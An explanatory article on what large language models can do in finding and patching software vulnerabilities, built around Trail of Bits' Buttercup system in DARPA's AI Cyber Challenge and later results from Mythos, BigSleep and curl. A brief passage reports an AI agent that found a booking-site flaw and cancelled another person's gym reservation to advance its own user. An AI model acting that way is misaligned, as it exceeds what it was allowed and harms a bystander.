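# Michael Brown on what large language models can and cannot do in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

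## Michael Brown's position and the competition that shaped it

Michael Brown is a principal security engineer at Trail of Bits, a New York firm that does security research for government agencies and private clients, and he leads its research on artificial intelligence and machine learning. He was the lead designer of Buttercup, a program that finds and repairs security flaws in software without human help. In August 2025 Buttercup took second place in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Much of what Brown argues publicly is about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and code and generate both. He thinks they do well on small security tasks when given the information they need, but badly when an engineer hands them the whole job.

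Brown's interest in the subject predates the LLM boom. In *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026), a podcast interview for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), he said he flew US Army helicopters for about eight years, then went to Georgia Tech to research software analysis, compilers and machine learning, and worked on his first DARPA programme in 2019. The interview came out in February 2026, but he recorded it about a month after Buttercup's release, so his remarks date from around September 2025.

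### From a flaw to a fix

A bug is any flaw in a program, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use. For example, a program for opening pictures might trust the width that a picture file declares and copy that many bytes into a space too small for them. An attacker who writes a false width into a file can then overwrite the neighbouring memory and perhaps take control of the program.

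One way to find a vulnerability is static analysis, which means examining the code without running it. It produces a list of suspicious places, many of them harmless. Another way is fuzzing, which means running the program on very many generated inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer needs a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds the inputs to one part of the software. The fuzzer usually starts with a few inputs, called seeds, and alters them to make new ones. Engineers also build a test version of the program with sanitizers, which are checks that report errors such as illegal memory access even when the program would otherwise have kept running.

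A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input that triggers the flaw when the program runs. Here it would be a picture file with a false width, and anyone who doubts the flaw can open the file and watch the program fail. The repair, or patch, might be one line that compares the width with the space available. Patch validation checks that the PoV no longer works and that everything else still does. A patch that made the program refuse all pictures would stop the PoV but fail validation, because the program could no longer open valid pictures.

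### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

AIxCC asked teams to automate that whole sequence. Each built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), software that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities on its own. Forty-two teams competed and seven reached the final. Trail of Bits (2025) described human interaction as "strictly prohibited", and the organisers enforced this by cutting off the teams' access to their own systems when a round opened.

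Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the teams' code and the organisers' records. It ran for about 143 hours. The 48 scored challenges came from real open-source projects in the languages C and Java, and they contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written themselves. Some challenges covered a whole codebase and others only a recent change to one. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set out what a system could earn:

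| Submission | Most points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | Crash the program reproducibly through a supplied harness |
| Patch | 6 | Remove the flaw and pass the project's functional tests |
| Assessment | 1 | Judge correctly whether a static-analysis report described a real flaw |
| Bundle | 7 | Link the proof, patch and report that belonged to the same flaw |

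The first three lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. If a bundle contained a wrong link, its points were subtracted instead of added. A patch also had to prevent crashes from every input that any team or the organisers had produced for the same flaw, so a patch that blocked only one route to the crash earned nothing.

The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. The penalty grew faster as accuracy fell. A system that was wrong half the time lost about 6% of its points, and one wrong four times in five lost about 41%.

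The contest defined a vulnerability as a flaw that could cause a crash through a harness, so a suspicion without proof could earn little. The final did allow patches without a proof of vulnerability (PoV), but Brown has pointed out that teams still needed PoVs to score high. Buttercup's result is evidence about finding and fixing flaws that can be confirmed by running the program, and weaker evidence about flaws that never cause a visible failure.

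In January 2024, in Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, Brown objected to DARPA's draft rules, which suggested that it would put published vulnerabilities back into current versions of open-source programs. Commercial LLMs had almost certainly been trained on those vulnerabilities and the blog posts explaining them, so a system could score by recalling them. He expected high-scoring LLM systems to "likely struggle when used outside the competition". He asked DARPA to avoid flaws older than the models' training data and to keep at least 65% of the projects secret before each stage.

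DARPA mostly addressed Brown's concern. Andrew Carney, the programme's manager, said in *AIxCC*, a DARPA podcast episode from September 2025, that the inserted flaws were new and that no person or LLM had seen them. The rules for the final also kept all the projects secret until the round began. But the flaws were inserted into public code, and Brown conceded in the OpenSSF interview that this made patching somewhat easier, since the models' training data included the code they had to repair.

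DARPA announced the result on 8 August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits took $3 million with 219.4 points, and Theori took $1.5 million with 210.7. Trail of Bits finished ahead of Theori because it was more accurate. According to figures from Zhang and colleagues, Theori led by about seven points before accuracy penalties, which took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits.

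### The best technique for each part

Trail of Bits' slides from the same convention, *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), give the rule behind the design: break the problem down, use the best technique for each sub-problem, and "Don't expect LLMs to do things they aren't good at!" In the OpenSSF interview, Brown said he gives work to an LLM when the task is small, the team can supply plenty of context, and the model has tools to ensure its output is valid before the next stage depends on it. He said it is "way too much to ask" a model to find a program's vulnerabilities, prove them and fix them without making a mistake. He thinks the same of people. A junior developer asked to write an entire application will probably produce something poor, but can often manage a bug fix.

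In Buttercup, this meant that fuzzers did most of the work of proving flaws, while LLMs supplied seeds and wrote patches. Brown gave the reason for this division in an interview at DEF CON in 2024. *Inside DEF CON*, Trail of Bits' summary from September that year, describes conventional computing as prescriptive because engineers give the system an algorithm that produces the solution. It describes machine learning as descriptive because engineers supply many examples of right and wrong answers, and the system forms its own model from them. The summary recommends machine learning for "fuzzy" problems that now depend on scarce specialists.

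He gave fuller examples in the Unsupervised Learning podcast *A Conversation with Michael Brown About Designing AI Systems* (22 August 2025). Finding the shortest route through many cities is very hard, but a programmer can write steps that reach a decent route. Fuzzing is similar, since its recipe is to keep trying inputs until something crashes. Nobody can write rules that recognise a cat from the colours of pixels, because cats twist about and hide behind things, but there are millions of pictures of cats to learn from. Patching resembles this second problem because no general recipe exists for repairing odd bugs, but public code repositories hold great numbers of past repairs.

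Brown therefore asks first whether a model has examples to draw on. It has few for analysing the firmware of an obscure chip, because there is almost nothing about it on the internet. He then asks whether the data has a regular structure. House price data does, since every house has a floor area and a location, and a model can fit a curve to them. He argues that vulnerabilities have hardly any dimensions in common. For example, a flaw in a web page's script and a memory error in a home router share almost no measurable features.

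The second test seems less useful than the first. Patches deal with the same scattered collection of flaws, and Brown counts patching among the best uses of an LLM. The distinction he drew in the podcast between asking a model to establish a fact and asking it to build on one seems to matter more for patching. Buttercup asks for a patch only after a crash has shown that the flaw is real.

### How errors compound

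The rest of his argument is that the chance of failure compounds over the steps of a job. If a job has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. For example, if each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Brown's own example in the Unsupervised Learning podcast also has five steps, of which the third and fourth suit a model. He advises engineers against using the model for the other steps, because a mistake in the first or second gives the third and fourth bad input. The last step is usually a check on correctness, which ordinary code does well, while a model tends to pass its own work.

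Brown then described a chain of fifteen steps, each 99% reliable, but his figures were imprecise. He said the answers would be wrong "almost 80%" of the time if the chain were long enough. Fifteen such steps all succeed about 86% of the time, and it takes around 160 steps for the failure rate to reach 80%. His remedy, running some of the steps as ordinary code, still helps. If twelve of the fifteen steps run as code that never fails, the remaining three all succeed about 97% of the time. At 100 jobs a day, a rate Brown mentioned, that means about three failures instead of fourteen.

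The formula assumes that nothing catches an error before it does damage. If each 90% step has a dependable check and one independent retry, its success rate rises to 99%, and the success rate of the five-step job rises from 59% to about 95%. Brown's argument therefore depends as much on the checking tools as on the small tasks, and a model that could reliably test its own work would weaken the case for splitting up the job.

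The formula also assumes independence, and Brown thinks results in practice are worse than it predicts. When a model takes steps in the wrong order, the mistake stays in its context window, the text it works from, and makes recovery harder. He wants the model to have only enough context to define the problem.

For these reasons, the team used ordinary code to set the order of work in Buttercup. Models that plan their own steps had become available by the final, and the team considered using one. Brown said the team decided against it because the model would have cost more and, at best, reproduced a sequence that specialists had already written.

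Brown's argument puts the reliability of a deterministic step at 100%, which is generous given Buttercup's record. In the second practice round, according to the Trail of Bits slides, a problem with the length of a filename stopped the system after three of 18 challenges. In the final, Zhang and colleagues found no sign of activity from Buttercup after the third of seven phases.

Brown told OpenSSF that once the team had chosen a technique for each part, the rest "became an engineering challenge to chain them together". Zhang and colleagues agree with him that engineering was important. They conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking, that Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working, and that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

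The scores are weaker evidence that a hybrid design beats one that leaves more to the model. Theori built its system around LLM agents, which work in steps and can use tools, and gave them much more freedom than Buttercup did. On Java, Theori scored 106.3 points to Buttercup's 63.8, and nearly all the Java vulnerabilities came early, while most systems were still running.

### From doubt to surprise

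Brown was at first sceptical of LLMs in particular. In July 2023 Brown and Heidy Khlaaf, who then directed Trail of Bits's work on machine-learning assurance, told the White House science office in *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI* that such models were "ultimately poorly suited for vulnerability discovery and remediation". They wrote that LLMs did no better than random guessing on programs that were not public, and that their apparent skill elsewhere was probably memorisation. The two already recommended a "best-of-both worlds" combination of AI and conventional tools, but the AI they meant was a different kind of model that works on the graph-like structure of a program. Brown still used the phrase for Buttercup in 2025, but by then the AI in the combination was LLMs.

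Brown told OpenSSF that at one point he expected the contest to lean too heavily on AI and "fall on its face", and that he looked forward to saying so. Buttercup used LLMs in two critical areas, and they did much better in both than he had expected. Patching surprised him most. Better models are part of the reason, since the team moved to a newer generation between the semi-final and the final, but he said the results had already impressed him in the first year.

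Other competitors had similar doubts. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, recalled in the DARPA episode that teams had expected traditional program analysis to win. Brown said in the same episode that the long-standing promise of AI to give defenders the scale they need to keep up with attackers "was finally delivered on".

Brown revised his estimate of how well a model does a small task, but he still objected to handing a model the whole job. He told OpenSSF that the contest had vindicated this objection. However, he added that newer reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI try to break a large problem down before solving it, so they do some of the planning that his team had written by hand.

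## Finding a vulnerability and proving that it is real

Brown most doubted LLMs' ability to turn a suspected vulnerability into a proof of vulnerability (PoV). In the OpenSSF interview, he said they did poorly when asked to read code and come up with an input that would crash it, or even one that would make the program reach a particular point. Fuzzers did "a great job of this", he said, but they took a long time.

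Reaching a given point in a program can be hard. Suppose the picture-opening program runs the faulty copying step only if a file starts with four particular bytes and a checksum matches the rest of the contents. A model that only reads the code has to work out the right bytes without running anything. A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the format, because it keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them further, but a random guess at four bytes is right only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

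Brown's team therefore had an LLM write the seeds. A model that has learned from many descriptions of picture formats can produce a file with the right opening bytes, and the fuzzer can take over from there. The model doesn't have to be right every time, because a bad seed only wastes a moment of computing time. Brown wanted the seeds to cover the code behind each harness sooner, because the contest allowed little time. He also wanted them to steer the fuzzers towards crashes that an attacker could use, since fuzzers on their own find bugs of every kind.

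### Why a crash counts as proof

A hallucinated bug is a vulnerability that a model reports but doesn't exist. For example, a model might report that nothing checks the width of an image, even though a function in another file checks it. The report can be as detailed and confidently worded as one about a real flaw, so somebody has to study the code to tell the difference.

Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, thinks AI tools tend to give users what they ask for even when it isn't there. In CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*, he called this a reasonable bias in a tool for exploring code but "a ruinous one for a triage queue", where people have to check every report. After a rise in such reports, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, responded by insisting that researchers reproduce AI-assisted findings and supply a working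 demonstration.

Running the program on the PoV's input shows whether it fails, so nobody has to judge the model's argument. Hallucinated bugs cannot cause a failure, so the test removes them however persuasive the reports are. The main exception is a crash that the harness causes by calling the code in a way no sensible program would.

Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* that a crash can validate what an agent finds in software security, but only expert reasoning can show whether a supposed flaw in a cryptographic proof is real.

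However, a crash shows only that a bug exists, not that an attacker could gain anything from it. Failing to produce a crash also doesn't show that the code is sound.

### How Buttercup searches

According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!*, Buttercup starts with a code repository in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and builds the program both with and without sanitizers. Two conventional tools, tree-sitter and CodeQuery, index the code so the LLM can look up the parts it needs.

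The LLM then writes seeds for a fuzzer (libFuzzer for C, Jazzer for Java). If an input triggers a sanitizer, crashes the program or makes it run past a time limit, Buttercup records the input as a PoV. One flaw can produce many crashing inputs, so Buttercup removes duplicates and passes only the distinct crashes on for patching.

Buttercup never relies on the LLM's opinion that a flaw exists. This limits it to finding flaws that a harness can reach and that cause a visible failure.

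### What the contest's systems found

Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities in the AIxCC final. Trail of Bits said Buttercup's PoVs covered 20 of the 25 classes on a standard list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. These classes ranged from memory errors to injection flaws, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command.

According to DARPA, the organisers inserted 70 flaws into 54 million lines of code, and the teams together found 54 of them, or 77%. The share may have been higher, since Zhang and colleagues counted only 63 known flaws in the scored challenges. Buttercup's 28 were at most 40% of DARPA's 70, and it would probably have found more if it had kept running through the later phases.

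The teams also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws, which are better evidence of practical value than the flaws the organisers wrote for the contest. After the final, DARPA paid the finalists to search important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite.

Trail of Bits also advertised "90% accuracy" for Buttercup without defining the figure. It seems to be the share of Buttercup's submissions that were right, because the announcement went on to praise Buttercup for correctly linking bugs with their PoVs and patches. If so, the figure leaves out every flaw that Buttercup missed, though a reader could easily take it for the share of flaws found. A system that submits a flaw only after seeing a crash should score well on such a measure.

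### The case for letting the model search

In March 2026 the security researcher Thomas Ptacek published *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay that took nearly the opposite view of what LLMs could do. Moore (2026), who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, recommended it on 30 March. A few days later the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted its main prediction, that within months much of the most important vulnerability research would consist of pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days". A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about.

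Ptacek argued that a leading model has already absorbed huge amounts of source code and every documented class of bug. To find a vulnerability, a researcher matches code against those classes, then works out whether an input can reach the weak spot and what an attacker could do there. Ptacek considered these the kinds of search that LLMs do best, and noted that an agent never gets bored. This contradicts Brown's view of how well LLMs can find inputs that reach a given point in a program. Ptacek also thought it helped that an attack either works or fails, because the agent can test its own attempts. Both men value such tests, but they disagree about whether the model or the fuzzer should do most of the searching.

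Anthropic soon supplied evidence for Ptacek's side. In April it restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. According to Schneier's summary in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the company claimed that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The company also claimed that Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

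In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had built. One let an attacker run code on a victim's machine through the Chrome browser after a single click, and another did so on Linux without a click. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems (quoted in Birchler, *AI thinks different*, 2026).

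Anthropic sells these models, and a "security issue" may be trivial. But similar evidence comes from outside Anthropic. A ProPublica investigation, which Techdirt republished, described a recorded Microsoft meeting from May. According to one slide, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April. When an engineer asked whether the model had lived up to the hype, a manager said yes.

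Other companies' models have had comparable results. On 19 August, the security firm Wiz used models from Google and OpenAI to find a flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web. According to a timeline that Willison reproduced, Wiz took two more days to confirm that attackers could run code on sites built with Drupal and WordPress without logging in. Google's analysis of published vulnerabilities also suggests that AI finds serious flaws. In *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, Kovacs (2026) reported that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely.

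Brown's claim no longer holds for the best agents. They can write working attacks, which is usually harder than naming an input that causes a crash. Brown was talking about asking a model to name the answer just from looking at code, whereas an agent can write an input, run the program, look at what happened and try again. The process still includes a PoV, but the agent now produces it. Bourzikas, whose company tried Mythos on 50 of its own code repositories, said that one of the two abilities that set Mythos apart was writing its own code to confirm that a flaw was exploitable.

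### BigSleep against Fuzzilli

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, has compared the two kinds of search directly. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) covers BigSleep, an LLM agent, and Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines. Google runs both on new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change within hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

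Groß counted their reports from April to September 2026, and the leader changed with the method of counting:

| What the count includes | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's lead in the top row came partly from configuration problems with little effect on security, and Fuzzilli's in the middle row came partly from duplicates. In one case, the software that sorts the crashes apparently counted a duplicate as a new bug because the program crashed in a slightly different place. The bottom row is the fairest comparison, and Groß called it roughly a tie.

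The two tools overlapped in only 25% of the specific bugs they reported. Groß warned that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that once either tool reports a flaw, an engineer fixes it and the other tool can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both approaches could have found. That overlap was about 60%.

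On either estimate, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches, and Groß recommends using both. BigSleep's result is impressive because V8 is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world and Fuzzilli was built for this kind of target. But BigSleep's findings went through the same automated crash handling as the fuzzer's, so the comparison supports using a model to search for vulnerabilities but not accepting its findings without a test.

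### Five "confirmed" flaws in curl

Curl, a tool and code library for transferring data, runs in phones, cars and televisions worldwide. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report on a Mythos scan that someone with access to the model had run on 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

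The curl team spent several hours on the five and agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. In these cases the model had described real behaviour but was wrong about what curl guarantees to programmers who use it. A crash might not have shown whether curl was at fault, since a programmer who ignores the instructions can make many libraries crash.

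The scan also missed flaws. The next release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* credits a community effort after the scan with finding them. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was already there when Mythos scanned curl.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing. That seems too strong a claim to base on one scan of one unusually well-tested project. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so fewer easy bugs remained. Stenberg also thinks AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any earlier code analyser.

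He had also seen the reports from outside researchers improve. Poor AI-generated reports had earlier been a serious problem for the project, which stopped paying rewards for bugs. From about March 2026, most reports were detailed and of high quality. The maintainer of rclone, another file-transfer tool, had a similar experience. In a comment that Willison quoted in August, he estimated that about 75% of security reports contained something that needed attention.

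A second test of curl, in November, showed that a bug can be real without being a vulnerability. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free scanning service for open-source projects, sent the curl team 45 supposed vulnerabilities with the means to reproduce them. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The fix proposed for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

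So 91% of the reports described a real defect, but only 11% described a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. The results suggest that reproducing bugs filters out false reports, as Brown wants, though it did much less to show which bugs mattered.

### Flaws that never crash

A logic bug makes a program break the rules it is supposed to follow, but the program may still run smoothly. In an example Willison quoted in August 2026, an AI agent was trying to move its user up the waiting list on a gym's booking site when it discovered that the site let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It then cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list. Nothing crashed, and no sanitizer would have reported an error. Recognizing the flaw requires knowing that people should only be able to cancel their own bookings. Programmers call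 such a rule an invariant, and they often don't write it down.

Discussing logic bugs with Cybersecurity Dive in 2026, Brown said that automated tools can "push their boundaries more" now that models have a better grasp of context. This is a broader role than LLMs had in Buttercup, where they helped fuzzers find crashes. As an example of this grasp of context, Stenberg said that AI analysers can detect when a comment doesn't match what the code beneath it does.

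Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using an LLM to find logic bugs. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the researchers used 21 logic bugs made public between 2016 and 2026: nine in SQLite, eight in a PNG image library and four in two compression tools.

The simplest method was code review, in which an agent reads the code and looks for broken rules. In another, the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct, which should expose where it is not. The other two methods combined an LLM with a conventional tool. One used a fuzzer, and the other used a symbolic execution engine, which treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would send the program down each path.

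The model received the faulty code without the fix. In the blind trials, it had to infer the invariant for itself, while in the informed trials, the researchers supplied it. They ran each method three times on each bug, and the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions. With the model Claude Mythos 5, the scores out of 21 were:

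| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with an LLM's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with an LLM's help | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Buttercup's division of labour doesn't work for these bugs. The fuzzer had nothing to detect, and the model did better by reading the code. But code review found 20 bugs, up from 11, once the researchers supplied the invariant, which fits Brown's view that LLMs do best on narrow tasks with plenty of context.

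Newer models also needed less help. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, around the time of Brown's OpenSSF interview, so his low opinion of models that search for bugs by reading code was reasonable for the models available then.

The study is weaker evidence about whether models can prove that a bug is real. The researchers could confirm a finding by comparing the software with a repaired version, which doesn't exist for an undiscovered bug. The score also ignored wrong guesses, so a model could submit 999 useless inputs and still get credit for one that worked. In a separate round, the researchers did find previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and a part of Linux that checks small programs before they run. The models could not have remembered those bugs from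 published reports.

Turning the rule itself into a test is one way to get an outside check without a crash. In another project, Anthropic had an agent work out properties that popular Python libraries should have, such as that sorting a sorted list changes nothing. The agent then wrote tests that tried each property on many generated inputs, and found hundreds of potential bugs. This is close to Brown's arrangement, since the LLM proposes a rule and a conventional tool looks for an input that breaks it. But an LLM can hallucinate a rule as easily as a bug, and correct code will then fail the test. Anthropic's researchers reviewed each bug carefully before reporting any to the libraries' maintainers.

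## Writing patches and knowing that they are correct

Brown gave patching to LLMs partly because, as he told OpenSSF, there weren't really any great conventional tools for writing patches. A patch is also a small, focused piece of code, like the single bug fix in his comparison with a junior developer.

Buttercup's patch rate was well above his prediction in both the semi-final and the final, and he called the patcher the project's "biggest success".

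### How Buttercup writes a patch

When the project began, most people used LLMs by typing into a chat window. Brown's team had seen some early research on dividing a hard problem among several agents, and built the patcher that way. Trail of Bits counts seven agents, which it describes in its slides as software, security and quality engineers. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the code, name four roles: finding the root cause, planning the fix, writing it, and working out why an attempt failed. The counts may differ only because the two groups define a separate agent differently.

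The patcher works as follows:

1. The agents receive the sanitizer's report on a crash and up to 15 inputs that trigger it. They look up the functions and data types involved in an index that static analysis tools have built.
2. One agent explains the cause of the crash and another chooses a way to fix it.
3. A third agent receives the relevant pieces of code and returns each with its old and new versions, so that ordinary code can swap one for the other.
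4. Ordinary code builds the patched program, runs the PoVs again and runs the project's own tests.
5. If anything fails, the reflection agent studies the error and advises the others on what to change.

The loop ends when the PoVs no longer work and the program otherwise still works. The agents run in a mostly fixed order, although an LLM decides how to recover from errors. According to the Trail of Bits slides, the patcher was fewer than 6,000 lines of Python and its preferred model was GPT-4.1.

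Buttercup also used patches to sort its crashes. If one patch stopped two crashes that looked different, Buttercup treated them as the same flaw.

### Patches in the contest

Buttercup produced 19 successful patches in the AIxCC final. Zhang and colleagues counted 24 patches from Buttercup, excluding duplicates, so five were wrong even though Buttercup had tested them. Dividing the 19 patches by the 28 vulnerabilities that Buttercup found would be risky, because a patch sometimes fixed flaws that the system had not found.

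One of the successful patches changed a single line. Another patch was over 300 lines long, the largest any team submitted, and Trail of Bits took its length as a sign that Buttercup understood complex code. Length is weak evidence of that, since a patch that adds checks in many places can be longer than one that fixes the cause.

According to DARPA, the teams together patched 43 of the 70 flaws the organisers had inserted and 11 of the 18 previously unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues instead count 25 previously unknown flaws, of which 12 were patched. They also list seven Java flaws that nobody patched, four of which were infinite loops. A program stuck in a loop doesn't crash at a particular line, so the agents had little evidence of where to look.

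### What the models had seen before

Brown conceded that the models had trained on the open-source code they had to repair, although the inserted flaws were new. If the organisers made a flaw by altering existing code, a model that remembered the original could have fixed the flaw by restoring it.

Memorised fixes are a bigger problem in tests that use published vulnerabilities. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 300 such vulnerabilities and compared their patches with the developers' own. On average, 25% were nearly the same, compared with 11% when the underlying models worked without access to the rest of the project.

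A close match doesn't prove that a model remembered the fix. Some bugs have one obvious repair, and an agent that can read the whole project is more likely to find it. Still, the overlap is large enough to make high scores on old flaws suspect. When Shen and colleagues moved flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code, the share of near-identical patches fell almost to zero.

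### How a wrong patch can pass every test

One crash is enough to prove that a bug exists, but no number of passed tests proves that a patch is right. Suppose the picture-opening program stores each picture row by row. An ordinary pixel takes three bytes and a pixel with transparency takes four:

```c
int row_size(Picture *p) {
    return p->width * 3;          // the cause
}

void load_row(Picture *p, char *data) {
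    char *row = malloc(row_size(p));
    memcpy(row, data, p->width * p->bytes_per_pixel);  // the crash
    // ...
}
```

The program always reserves three bytes per pixel, so a transparent picture overflows the space. An agent that looks only at the crash might change the `memcpy` line to copy `row_size(p)` bytes. The PoV then stops working, and all the project's tests pass if they open only ordinary pictures. But transparent pictures lose the last quarter of every row, and any other function that relies on `row_size` can still overflow. The right fix is to multiply by `bytes_per_pixel` in `row_size`.

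Shen and colleagues describe a real bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby passes up to 14 arguments to a function separately, but packs 15 or more into a list. For one kind of assignment, the compiler miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read the wrong memory.

The developers corrected the compiler, whereas the agent added a check at the point of the crash for whether the value was a list. Other routines could still crash in the same way. If the first argument was a list, mruby used the wrong arguments and gave a wrong answer without reporting an error.

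Agents often patch the place where a program crashes. For 92 of the 300 published flaws, the developers fixed code outside the functions listed in the crash report. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, still changed one of the listed functions in 64% of those cases, and its patches stopped the PoV.

*PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the AIxCC organisers checked patches by hand after the contest because of such errors. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its winning system, reports that the system submitted patches that had passed its internal tests for 42 flaws, but the organisers accepted only 31.

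Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler agents on the 63 contest flaws, supplying a PoV for each flaw. Experts reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a minimal agent (46%). Some patches dealt with an infinite loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

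Buttercup did better than the simpler agents, with 21% of its patches wrong. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the more accurate contest systems tested patches against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program, or had an LLM criticise the patch. However, the contest systems mostly patched flaws they had found themselves, and those flaws may have been easier than the full set.

### Patching with the models of 2026

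Models have improved since Brown described his surprise. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model, all current in February, on the same 63 flaws. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. But about 20% of their patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong.

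The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand and sorted the 145 wrong ones by cause, sometimes assigning a patch more than one cause. The most common fault, with 55 cases, was changing something the program was supposed to do. In 38 cases the patch treated the symptom, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak.

Shen and colleagues then tested Buttercup's design with a much newer model. Their benchmark has 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, all of which need a repair outside the functions in the crash report. To test each patch, they fuzzed the program for more inputs that triggered the same flaw. They also compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's own tests. Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck both ran GPT-5.6 Sol, while Team Atlanta's Atlantis combined it with Claude Opus 4.8:

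| System | Stopped the original PoV | Also stopped related crashes | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Codex beat Buttercup by more than 16 percentage points when both used the same model. In 23.5% of the tasks, Buttercup's search for context failed to find the relevant code, so it produced no patch. Codex can explore the project itself. This is a problem for Brown's view, because he relies on the surrounding software to give the model the context it needs.

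When Buttercup did stop the PoV, though, its patch passed every check 59% of the time, close to the 61% for Codex, although Buttercup may have managed only the easier tasks. It could also make crude mistakes. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, it prevented an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

The benchmark is harder than ordinary patching because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose causes lie away from where the program crashes. It also tests a 2025 design with a model the design wasn't built for. Even so, a fixed sequence of agents no longer seems the best way to use a strong model for patching.

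### The FLAWED study

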